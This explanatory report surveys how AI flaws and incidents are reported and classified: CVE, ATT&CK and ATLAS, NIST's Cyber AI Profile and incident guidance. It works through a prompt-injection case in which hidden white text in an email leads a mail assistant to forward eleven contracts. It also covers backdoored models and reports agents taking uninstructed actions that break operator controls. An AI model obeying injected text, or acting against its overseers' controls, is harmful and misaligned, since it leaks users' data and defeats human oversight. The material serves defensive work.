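The two camps come closest to agreeing on deliberately sabotaged models. Palo Alto Networks complains that CVE excludes backdoored models, which behave normally until they meet a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that these might deserve CVE numbers, because people can track a specific sabotaged file. The CVE Program already lets its numbering authorities assign numbers to products that someone has modified to make them malicious, but forbids them to number general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a popular model could therefore qualify,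 while a model that a criminal built to be malicious from the start probably couldn't.

### Should AI red teams join the security ones?

The same disagreement affects red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Sinha and colleagues think AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of ordinary security red-teaming. They base this on a review of 69 papers on ordinary red teams and 99 on AI red teams. No paper in the first group described a team exploiting an AI component, and none in the second described scanning a system for weaknesses or agreeing terms with its owner beforehand, which are routine steps for ordinary red teams.

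Sinha and colleagues mainly argue that attackers will use whichever part of a system is easiest to attack, whether or not it is AI. The mail-assistant attack needed a believable supplier email, a hidden instruction, and a mail system that let eleven contracts out. A team that tested only the model would have missed the mail system's weakness, and a team that tested only the network would have missed the instruction. Sinha and colleagues also expect that adding AI to established procedures, such as written rules about what testers may do, will be cheaper than inventing new ones. They point out that security teams did the same for the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

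Supporters of separate reporting want dedicated centres for coordinating AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They worry that following security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing subject. They also have a point about expertise, because AI red teams look for problems such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and experience of breaking into networks is little help with that. Sinha and colleagues accept that teams would need to consult psychologists, or virologists for questions about weapons.

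The review is better evidence that the two groups publish separately than that they work separately, because companies rarely publish the results of their own security tests. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* also slightly weakens its argument that AI and software vulnerabilities aren't different in kind by spending several pages on failures peculiar to AI. Even so, merging makes sense for agents that can send mail or run programs, where a wrong answer can quickly lead to a break-in, though it makes less sense for a chatbot that can only talk.

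### The OECD's form and the missing attacker

People who collect reports of AI harm have the opposite problem. In February 2025, the OECD proposed a common framework for AI incident reports with 29 pieces of information. ETSI, a European standards body, built a standard record on it in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). The record's fields include the type and severity of harm, the country, the industry, the effect on human rights and how autonomously the system acted. It has a field for whether the harm was intentional, but none for the attacker's identity, access or technique.

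The manufacturer could use such a form to report that an assistant with permission to send mail had leaked the company's contracts. A security team elsewhere would want to know how the instruction got in, which other products might obey it, and how many attackers already knew the trick. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post on the OECD's AI website that shares two authors with *Mind the Gap*, explains that warning everyone about a flaw does little extra harm if attackers widely know about it, but that if hardly any do, it is better to keep quiet until there is a fix.

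Adding security questions for everyone would also make someone reporting a robot injury or a human rights violation face pages of irrelevant questions about an attacker. The post therefore suggests either extra fields for security incidents only, or a flag that sends those incidents to a parallel process. The parallel process would need a clear way to transfer cases, because people often don't know at first whether an accident has exposed a vulnerability.

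ETSI's standard gives AI safety and AI security a common record for incidents while letting each community keep its own collection of reports. While preparing it, ETSI found a "basic bifurcation" between what the two communities need to know, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026). ETSI also published a small index entry that lists where a collection is and how to get access to it. It lists a third part of the standard, the "Security Container". Bieringer and colleagues say that ETSI chose their form in late 2025 as the basis for a security standard, presumably this third part.

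ISO and IEC are also turning the OECD's framework into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, with a target date of October 2027. The working draft lists 36 pieces of information for an incident report. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the project's editor, Garris, for a NIST workshop, presents the standard as a complement to CVE and ATLAS that describes the AI system and the harm. The standard won't specify who should report, to whom or when, so two countries could use identical forms and still collect reports of very different incidents.

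### New reporting routes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the CVE Program's public work on AI in 2026 has concerned flaws found by AI rather than flaws in AI systems. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a July forum on the subject. Participants complained of duplicate reports, false positives and invented flaws. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135 new CVE records for 2026, up 45.6% from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

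The program has also designed a six-month pilot that would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models discover in other suppliers' software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a person must check each finding, and the company must provide evidence that others can reproduce. Both requirements are sensible for ordinary software, but reproducible evidence would be hard to provide for an AI flaw that appears in 2% of attempts. The backlog also makes it harder to extend CVE to AI, since AI flaws would join the same queue and take longer to check than most.

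The main effort outside the CVE Program began with researchers who kept finding flaws and had nowhere suitable to report them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a proposal by 34 authors for standard reports, legal protection for outside researchers and a shared system for passing reports on. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then surveyed 12 existing systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (2026).

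FLARE-AI asks follow-up questions based on the kind of flaw, then produces one machine-readable report that the researcher can send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It connects to the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security can then review the report, contact other affected vendors and issue a CVE number if the flaw warrants one, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A flaw that doesn't fit CVE can still go to a developer or an AI incident database, so the researcher can report it without first settling which category it belongs to.

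FLARE-AI was still a demonstration in mid-2026 and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). Better delivery also solves only part of the problem. Even if the mail-assistant report reached every vendor with the same weakness on the same day, each would still have to work out what to do about a model that follows instructions in the emails it reads.

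## Can one catalogue describe both kinds of attack?

A flaw report concerns particular products. People need shared names for what attackers do to notice that forty companies suffered the same attack, or that criminals have started using a technique researchers published years ago. Network defenders have had such names since 2015 in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and AI security researchers have had them since 2021 in ATLAS, which MITRE also runs. In October 2026 MITRE added techniques for attacking AI systems to ATT&CK. ATT&CK now covers both kinds of attack in outline, but ATLAS still covers attacks on AI systems in much more detail.

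### How ATT&CK is built

ATT&CK sorts techniques by tactic, the attacker's aim, and divides many of them into sub-techniques. A procedure is how a known attacker or piece of malware carried out a technique, as documented in a cited report. For example, Initial Access is a tactic, phishing is one of its 11 techniques, and emailing a harmful attachment to a chosen person is a sub-technique. The procedure would describe the attachment that a particular spying group sent.

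Some techniques serve several aims. Valid Accounts, logging in with a real user's details, appears under at least four tactics in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide. Rees warns students to treat the catalogue as a vocabulary rather than a timeline, because attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones.

The current version dates from 13 October 2026. Its main part covers company networks and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE links these to 178 groups of attackers, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns.

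Each technique has a number, which makes the catalogue practical to use. Suppose a bank reports that intruders used T1566, the number for phishing, and T1021, which covers logging in to other computers remotely. A hospital's security team can search its own detection rules for both numbers, find that it has none for T1021, and write one. To help with this, MITRE publishes 1,770 "analytics", which describe what to look for in a system's records. Sundar (2026), who directs research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, explains in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* that MITRE has also matched techniques to lists of security controls, including one for cloud services in January 2026.

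MITRE (2026) says ATT&CK succeeded because it is based on real-world observations and provides a common language. MITRE's non-profit status probably helps too, since a security company would be reluctant to use a rival's numbering system in its reports. Even Anthropic, an AI company, used ATT&CK to sort the activity of the accounts it had banned.

Many techniques are things ordinary staff also do, such as compressing files, so a defender who matches an action to a technique number still has to work out from the context whether it is part of an attack.

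### What ATLAS borrows and adds

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft asked researchers in 2020 to record attacks on machine learning in ATT&CK. That October, MITRE, Microsoft and others instead released a separate catalogue in the same format, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021, with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies. It took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK, according to MITRE (2021).

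MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's July data file, has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. MITRE has rewritten their descriptions for AI. For example, an intruder might keep a foothold in a network by creating a new user account, but in an AI system by leaving behind poisoned training data.

The two tactics that ATT&CK lacks are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from knowing its internal workings to using a product that contains it. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* calls this the central variable in attacks on machine learning, because it determines which techniques are available. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model and practising attacks on it. The rival who copied the insurer's pricing model could do this on a private computer, where the insurer could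 not detect it.

The number of techniques in ATLAS grew by about 50% in eight months, but ATLAS is still only about a quarter of the size of ATT&CK's main part. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By the May 2026 release it had about 101 techniques, or 170 including sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders. EC-Council also gives a total of 170, and lists 57 case studies and 35 recommended defences.

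The two catalogues have also started to diverge. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth (avoiding notice) and Defense Impairment (breaking the victim's defences), according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. In July, ATLAS still had Defense Evasion, linked to the number that ATT&CK now uses for Stealth. This causes few problems, because the ATLAS tactic mostly covers evading AI-based malware detectors, which is a kind of stealth. But ATT&CK gets a major new version twice a year and ATLAS changes monthly, so anyone who translates between them has to keep checking for differences.

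### The mail-assistant incident in both catalogues

The table gives the closest match in each catalogue for the main steps of the mail-assistant incident.

| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder gets a chatbot to write the supplier's email | Generate Content (T1683) | Outside its main subject |
| The intruder prepares the hidden paragraph | Nearest is an entry on invisible characters | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) |
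| The email reaches the clerk's mailbox | Phishing (T1566) | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
| The assistant obeys the hidden paragraph | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| The assistant forwards eleven contracts | Automated Exfiltration (T1020) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

ATT&CK describes this incident much better than it would have a year earlier. According to Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* (2026), MITRE added the Generate Content entry in April 2026, with separate versions for written and audio-visual material. It added Indirect Prompt Injection in October. A responder mapping the incident at the start of the year could have recorded the incoming email and the outgoing contracts, but would have found no entry for the prompt injection that connected them.

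The match is still poor in several places. ATT&CK's phishing entry mainly covers messages that get a person to act, but the clerk only asked for a summary. According to Hermes Codex, MITRE advises detecting social engineering by looking for a suspicious interaction followed by an unusual action that the user authorised, such as resetting a login, but the clerk authorised nothing unusual. Forwarding mail is also one of the assistant's normal jobs, so a rule for Automated Exfiltration would have to distinguish these eleven messages from ones the clerk wanted to send.

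An ATT&CK entry also comes close to describing the hidden paragraph. The entry, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, covers characters that a computer reads but doesn't display, and it mentions attackers who use them to put prompt injections in emails. The intruder used ordinary letters in white, which has the same effect, but software that searches for invisible characters would not find them.

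MITRE's two catalogues now give the same act different numbers, so a company that collects reports labelled with either one would have to match the numbers first, or it could count one attack twice. ATT&CK lists direct and indirect prompt injection as separate techniques, while ATLAS lists them as versions of one technique, according to MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*.

Neither the manufacturer nor the chatbot's provider could fill in the whole table alone, because each saw only half of the incident. The catalogues let them describe their halves in compatible terms, but combining the halves requires something else.

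### How ATLAS separates laboratory results from real attacks

An entry in ATT&CK normally means that a real intruder has used the technique. An entry in ATLAS may only mean that a researcher got it to work. Since September 2025, MITRE has therefore given each ATLAS technique one of three maturity labels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
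- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATLAS's labels matter when someone combines the two groups' evidence. Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), a security company's report that uses both catalogues, ranks the misuse of agents' tools and attacks on the AI supply chain as the most important current risks for companies that run language models. It bases the ranking on the number of public reports, counting real incidents and research cases together. If most of the reports came from researchers, the ranking would mainly reflect what researchers find interesting. Counting only techniques labelled "realized" would bring ATLAS closer to ATT&CK's standard of proof.

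But a security team that filtered for realized techniques in May 2026 would have left out the attack on the mail assistant, because PromptRiskDB, a website that copies ATLAS data, listed indirect prompt injection as "demonstrated" that month. One of the catalogue's closest case studies is a demonstration by researchers at the security company Zenity. According to Zenity Labs, a user asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant for a supplier's bank details, and text injected by an outsider makes it give fraudulent ones. The outsider doesn't need access to anyone's account.

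The labels also partly depend on which cases MITRE happens to know about. In the July data, searching for a victim's research in preprint repositories is "demonstrated", while searching for it in journals and conference proceedings is only "feasible". Journals are no harder for attackers to read, so the most likely explanation is that MITRE has a case study for one and not the other. A "feasible" label is therefore only weak evidence that an attack hasn't happened, although "realized" is good evidence that one has. A single incident is enough for "realized", so the label doesn't measure how common an attack is.

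### MITRE's Secure AI programme

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter report that its latest phase, which ended with the April 2026 update, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten defences, as well as the new case studies. The project also helped move ATLAS to monthly releases and let visitors filter techniques by maturity. It had earlier launched MITRE's scheme for sharing AI incidents.

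The sixteen contributing organisations include five banks (Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered), the hospital company HCA Healthcare, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Most of these employ network defenders, which is encouraging for a catalogue that began with machine learning. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the contributors. They run some of the most widely used AI assistants, so their logs probably contain many of the real attacks that ATLAS lacks.

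The project also produced a faster kind of report. In February 2026, MITRE investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's systems without continuous supervision. MITRE took incidents reported by the AI security community, matched them to ATLAS techniques and charted the order of the steps. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says that this revealed "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. For example, if five attacks on an agent all have to change its settings, protecting the settings stops all five. Network defenders have worked this way for years, and it is perhaps the most useful practice that ATLAS has adopted from them.

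ATLAS is much further behind on detection. MITRE planned to spend part of 2026 working out which records would reveal attacks on AI systems and what to look for in them. Until then, a security team can learn the name of an attack from ATLAS but not which logs to check for it. The project has also written playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot, so that teams can at least test whether they would notice them.

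### Does ATT&CK need an entry for AI orchestration?

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic argued that ATT&CK leaves out what makes the most dangerous users of AI dangerous. They named three behaviours that have no ATT&CK technique number: an AI system running the successive stages of an attack by itself, deciding in real time where to go next, and carrying out commands with no human involved. GTG-1002 showed all three behaviours, but the list of techniques it used was unremarkable.

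Defenders who judge attackers by the list of techniques they use may underestimate such a group. In October, TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a security director at the data company Cribl, made a similar argument from the victim's side. Looking up accounts, stealing passwords, moving to another computer and gathering files could all look routine if spread over several days, but in quick succession they suggest an intrusion. Cribl sells software for handling security data, so it benefits if companies analyse more of it, but the argument is sound.

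There is also a good case against adding a technique for orchestration. ATT&CK's techniques are ways of achieving an aim, and orchestration is a way of choosing among them. Defenders can rarely tell from a victim's logs whether a person or a model chose the techniques, so they would have trouble using the entry. According to Hermes Codex, MITRE emphasises that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack, not the attacker's aim.

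So far, MITRE has recorded AI in other parts of the catalogue. The April release, which came out five weeks before Anthropic's study, added entries for GTG-1002's campaign and the LAMEHUG malware. Anthropic had used the previous version, so its study missed these. The April release also added Query Public AI Services, which covers attackers who use chatbots to research a target. In October, MITRE added a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. None of the 22 techniques that Rees lists under Execution, or the nine under Resource Development, describes an agent that plans and links the steps of an attack.

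Attack Flow, MITRE's format for drawing an attack as a sequence, may be a better place for this. Under Sundar's plans for 2026, its drawing tool would also accept ATLAS techniques. An analyst could then draw the mail-assistant incident as one chain, from the chatbot to the stolen contracts, using whichever catalogue describes each step better. Attack Flow would still need a way to mark whether a person, a script or a model chose the next step, and the answer would often be "unknown".

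### NIST, OWASP and Cisco

Several other organisations publish lists of attacks on AI, and they sort them differently because they wrote them for different readers.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. For models that generate text or images, one goal is misuse, which Cisco describes as using a model's abilities for harmful purposes, including producing content that supports cyberattacks. This category comes close to covering AI-enabled attacks, but only those in which the attacker has to get past the model's safeguards. The intruder's request for a polite email about an invoice probably didn't require bypassing safeguards.

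OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), the first entry on its Top 10 list, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but many researchers treat them as separate attacks. The choice of definition affects any comparison of figures. Iyer and colleagues found jailbreaks in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, but by OWASP's definition all 712 are about prompt injection.

One attack can therefore have many labels. *Prompt Injection*, a page from a personal project that cross-references these lists, matches prompt injection to an ATLAS technique, a NIST number and six entries in CWE, the list of software weaknesses. For ATT&CK, it gives only the general tactic of Execution.

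In December 2025, Cisco tried to cover everything in one framework. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. It also rates Cisco's framework and the existing ones "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven subjects. Cisco's framework got "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS got one "yes", for AI security, and four "no"s.

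Cisco, which sells AI security products, chose the subjects in the table. Several of them repeat the design principles of its own framework, such as covering harmful content, many kinds of media and groups of agents. ATLAS would have done much better in a table with subjects such as "evidence from real incidents" or "links to ATT&CK".

Some of the ratings are also hard to defend. Cisco gives ATLAS a "no" for "multi-agent/tools", although MITRE had added several techniques for attacking agents through their tools that September, three months before Cisco published. It also gives ATLAS a "no" for covering different media, although MITRE's *Indirect* entry on prompt injection explicitly includes multimedia. NIST's taxonomy gets only "partial" for AI security, although that is its entire subject and Cisco staff helped write it. Cisco is right that ATLAS leaves out offensive or harmful content,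 which MITRE never meant it to cover.

The framework may still be useful to a company that wants one list for both security and content problems, but the ratings are poor evidence that it should replace the others.

### MOSAIC

On 21 April 2026, representatives of several standards efforts met to try to connect their lists without writing another, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The founding participants were OWASP, NIST, the training organisation SANS, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026).

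According to the press release, conflicting guidance has led to real security incidents, but the evidence it cites is about a lack of skills. In a SANS survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to deal with current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. Teams could lack these skills even if there were only one framework. The stronger argument is that people who ask which framework to follow get different answers from different experts, as SANS says its students do.

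When MOSAIC launched, its only public product was a test version of a shared taxonomy on the open-source platform OpenCRE. The taxonomy links related terms and protections across the participating standards, so someone who starts from an OWASP risk can find the matching material in the others. MOSAIC also intended to create, among other things, common definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk", and a shared space for comparing plans. The definitions will probably be the hardest part, because the groups have long used these words differently. Linking the lists is easier because each organisation can keep its own.

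MITRE was not among the founding participants. Without it, MOSAIC could connect the guidance for companies on protecting their AI systems but leave out the two catalogues that record what attackers do.

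## How do government frameworks bring the two together?

Government frameworks help security chiefs plan for the attacks that catalogues only name. Several now cover both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. The main US example is NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which the agency now calls the Cyber SI Profile.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* slides (January 2026) list complaints from security staff. Training for AI and security specialists hardly overlapped, the two groups used different terms, and existing work on AI didn't connect to the way companies already managed security risks.

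### The Cybersecurity Framework and its three AI columns

NIST built the Profile on its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations already use to plan their security. The 2024 version has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026). NIST divides these into categories, and the categories into 106 outcomes. Each outcome describes a result but not how to achieve it. For example, under ID.RA-02, in the risk assessment category of "identify", an organisation receives threat intelligence from information sharing forums and other sources.

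A "community profile" applies the Framework to a particular group or subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) is a preliminary draft of one for AI. Its nine authors then worked at NIST or MITRE. They include Marissa Dotter, who co-wrote MITRE's account of how ATLAS has grown, and Michael Garris, who edits the planned ISO/IEC standard on AI incident reports.

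The draft has three "focus areas":

- **Secure:** protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, including their data and suppliers.
- **Defend:** using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, and managing the risks of doing so.
- **Thwart:** preparing for attackers who use AI.

Secure covers attacks on AI systems, and Thwart covers AI-enabled attacks. Megas and colleagues expect work in one area to improve work in another. For instance, what a company learns about attackers' use of AI should affect how it protects its own systems.

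Each outcome has a row in the Profile's tables, with general advice followed by a priority, AI-specific considerations and references for each focus area. Priority 1 marks the outcomes to address soonest, 2 those to address next, and 3 those that matter but are less urgent. Where Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply". They acknowledge that setting the priorities was "a subjective exercise".

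### One outcome, three sets of advice

The row for ID.RA-02, on receiving threat intelligence, is particularly relevant to the divide between network defenders and AI security researchers.

| | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Advice | Follow academic AI publications, where new jailbreaks and prompt injections are more likely to appear than in ordinary security sources | Use AI to scan and connect large amounts of threat intelligence, and collect material on attacks such as prompt injection from research and from ATLAS | Standard practices apply, but use academic papers and the results of security tests to plan future defences |

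The manufacturer whose mail assistant leaked eleven contracts could use this row fairly directly. Its security team presumably already receives phishing warnings. Under Secure, the team would start following AI research, where it might have learned about hidden text in emails before an intruder used it. Under Defend, the team might use AI to get through the extra reading. Thwart would add little to what the team already does.

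The Secure advice is good because it sends network defenders to evidence they rarely read. The Thwart advice is weaker because it leaves out the best sources on AI-enabled attacks, which are victims and AI companies' misuse reports. NIST reported that participants in its August and September 2025 working sessions said they wanted to share threat intelligence about AI, but the draft that followed gave this outcome the lowest priority level under Thwart.

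The rest of the risk assessment category has more advice for Secure than for Thwart. Of the nine outcomes from ID.RA-02 to ID.RA-10, seven have "standard cybersecurity practices apply" under Thwart, compared with five under Secure. Five of the nine have priority 1 under Thwart, including three of the seven with the standard text. For ID.RA-06, on choosing and tracking responses to risks, Megas and colleagues explain that AI makes attacks easier to carry out but doesn't change the necessary controls. In practice, the advice is to do familiar work sooner, which fits CISA's later finding that attackers' methods hadn't changed.

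The row on vulnerability reports, ID.RA-08, is harder to justify. It has priority 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI can exploit flaws quickly, but priority 3 under Secure, where the draft relies on standard practices. Elsewhere in the draft, Megas and colleagues warn that flaws in AI systems are harder to verify, diagnose and document than ordinary ones, and that some are inherent in the model. Standard practices won't help much with a flaw that appears in 2% of attempts. Megas and colleagues may have been thinking of companies that only use AI and can pass a report on to the supplier, but the draft is also meant for companies that develop AI.

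One of the Profile's more useful suggestions, listed under Secure in the row on identities and passwords (PR.AA-01), is to give AI systems their own traceable identities. If the assistant had had its own identity, the manufacturer's mail logs would have pointed to it instead of the clerk.

### What the workshops criticised

Early commenters on NIST's Profile wanted it to extend existing frameworks rather than "re-invent" the wheel, and to distinguish "AI-augmented" from "AI-native" attacks, according to NIST's (2025) slides for the first workshop that April. The second workshop, in January 2026, covered the draft Profile. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes of that discussion, including whether the Profile would stay up to date, the need for a consistent vocabulary, and requests for more specific guidance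 and examples.

The priorities caused the most trouble. Commenters found the definitions and the method unclear, and asked what it meant for one outcome to have three different priorities. In an April 2026 session, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the agency offered four options:

1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for work that should come first.
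3. Replace the priorities with a rating of how much AI changes the usual security work.
4. Remove the priorities and keep the advice and references.

NIST prefers the last option. It argues that priorities may become outdated as AI changes, and that removing them would make the Profile easier to combine with profiles for other subjects. But in its January slides, NIST had reported that security chiefs were already very busy and could benefit from prioritisation. Without the numbers, a small security team would have to work out the order of the 106 outcomes from the explanations. The numbers were subjective, so removing them wouldn't reduce accuracy much, but busy readers would lose the part they would probably have used first.

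Commenters also called the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous and warned that it might conflict with regulations. NIST's preferred new definition would make clear that the authors had identified no considerations specific to AI, and that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient within acceptable risk. The first claim does not establish the second, since a company's existing process may be unable to handle AI vulnerability reports even if the authors found no special advice about them.

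NIST accepted input from these sessions until 15 May 2026 and planned to write a first full public draft next. Its roadmap also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. In August, NIST still marked the Profile as a draft in its listing for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), and no later version appears to have come out by early December.

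### What a company can do with it

The Profile is mainly useful for planning. A board that asked for an "AI security" plan would see Secure and Thwart in separate columns and could ask who was responsible for each. NIST also wants organisations to compare their current practices with the outcomes to find gaps. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that two industry groups it runs, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, support the project, partly because it builds on a framework that companies have widely adopted.

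The Profile does much less to make evidence comparable. One company could say it had achieved ID.RA-02 because someone reads a weekly newsletter, and another because an analyst checks new ATLAS techniques against the company's logs every morning. Neither company has to submit its claim or the evidence for it.

NIST is also writing more detailed guidance, called control overlays, which adapts its existing catalogue of security controls to AI. It has planned five volumes for 2026 and early 2027: an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, the development of AI systems, and agents. For predictive AI, NIST starts with a typical use, looks up possible attacks in its own attack taxonomy, and chooses controls against them.

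All five volumes are about protecting AI systems, so Secure has a detailed companion and Thwart has none. This is reasonable if defending against attackers who use AI mostly means doing ordinary security well and quickly. But it will also keep NIST's guidance on AI-enabled attacks much thinner than its guidance on attacks against AI.

### A two-part guide to incident response

NIST also publishes a standard guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61. Its first guide on the subject dates from 1991, according to Nelson. NIST (2025) finished the latest revision that April. The revision is a community profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, so it uses the same six functions as the Cyber AI Profile.

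The mail-assistant incident shows why the guide needs changes. Responders usually contain an intrusion by disconnecting the affected computer, but disconnecting the clerk's laptop would probably achieve nothing, because the assistant runs on its provider's servers and can still reach the mailbox. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents suggested containing an agent through its permissions, for example by revoking its credentials, according to ExecutiveGov. Investigators would want the assistant's prompts, outputs and records of tool use. The vendor may hold these, so participants also wanted contracts to be clearer about vendors' duties after an incident. The records would contain the clerk's mail, and participants saw a conflict between keeping such records for investigations and protecting sensitive information, according to MeriTalk.

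In early November 2026, NIST summarised the workshop and its plans in a report, IR 8621, which sets no deadlines. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans to look at its log management guide and at what people need to share about AI incidents.

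The manufacturer's assistant would belong in Part A, because an attacker got it to leak information. The chatbot that wrote the email is harder to place. The agencies' working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident excludes this kind of help, so the email would presumably count as misuse and go in Part B, if NIST writes that part.

Sean McGregor, who presented the AI Incident Database at the same workshop, suggested that misuse becomes a security incident when the AI system has guardrails against it, because the attacker has then made a hosted model do something it was supposed to refuse. By that test, tricking a chatbot into writing malware that its provider forbids is a security incident, while asking it for a polite email about an invoice is only misuse.

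This makes sense for one provider, but it would produce odd statistics across several. Suppose two providers each receive the same 1,000 requests for malware and both comply. If only one forbids such requests, it would have 1,000 security incidents and look worse than the other, which would have none.

Separate parts could still spare responders many irrelevant instructions, but a team has to know which part applies. If a mailbox starts sending out contracts, the cause could be an attacker, a faulty AI assistant or a dishonest clerk. The guide would therefore need a common first stage for incidents with an unknown cause.

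### Incidents that an AI agent causes

Earlier US definitions treated the AI system as the thing at risk. SecurityWeek reported that a 2024 CISA exercise with more than 50 AI experts covered incidents that jeopardise an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. An AI agent that broke into a stranger's server on its own initiative wouldn't clearly have fit that description. By May 2026, NIST was inviting people to its workshop to discuss AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk", according to the invitation reproduced in PACC's *NIST Workshop on AI Incident Management*.

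Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside party, according to the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks the true number is probably over 80.

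On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. They introduced the term "SI control incident", which The National Law Review quotes in full. An event has to meet four conditions:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them.
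- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, which may be explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed those measures to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight.

A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

US law defines a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident is defined by its source, the AI agent. An event can meet both definitions, as the examples in the table below show.

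| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The mail assistant obeys white text and forwards contracts | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| A criminal directs an agent to break into a company | No, because its operator instructed it | Yes |
| An agent under test breaks into an outside company, though nobody told it to | Yes | Yes |
| An agent moves its operator's money without permission | Yes | Not necessarily |
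| A control stops an agent just before it leaves its test environment | Near-miss | Possibly |

Leaving out prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models keeps the category clear. The remedies also differ. If an agent departs from its instructions unprompted, the developer has a problem with the agent itself, but if it follows instructions in a stranger's email, the developer may mainly need to restrict what it reads and can do.

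But the exclusion makes an event harder to classify. If a log shows an agent contacting an outside server, investigators can't tell whether the action was uninstructed until they check what the agent read beforehand, which could be thousands of pages. Two companies with identical incidents could report different numbers because one investigated more thoroughly. A company that doesn't want to report a control incident would also have some incentive to find a stray instruction to blame.

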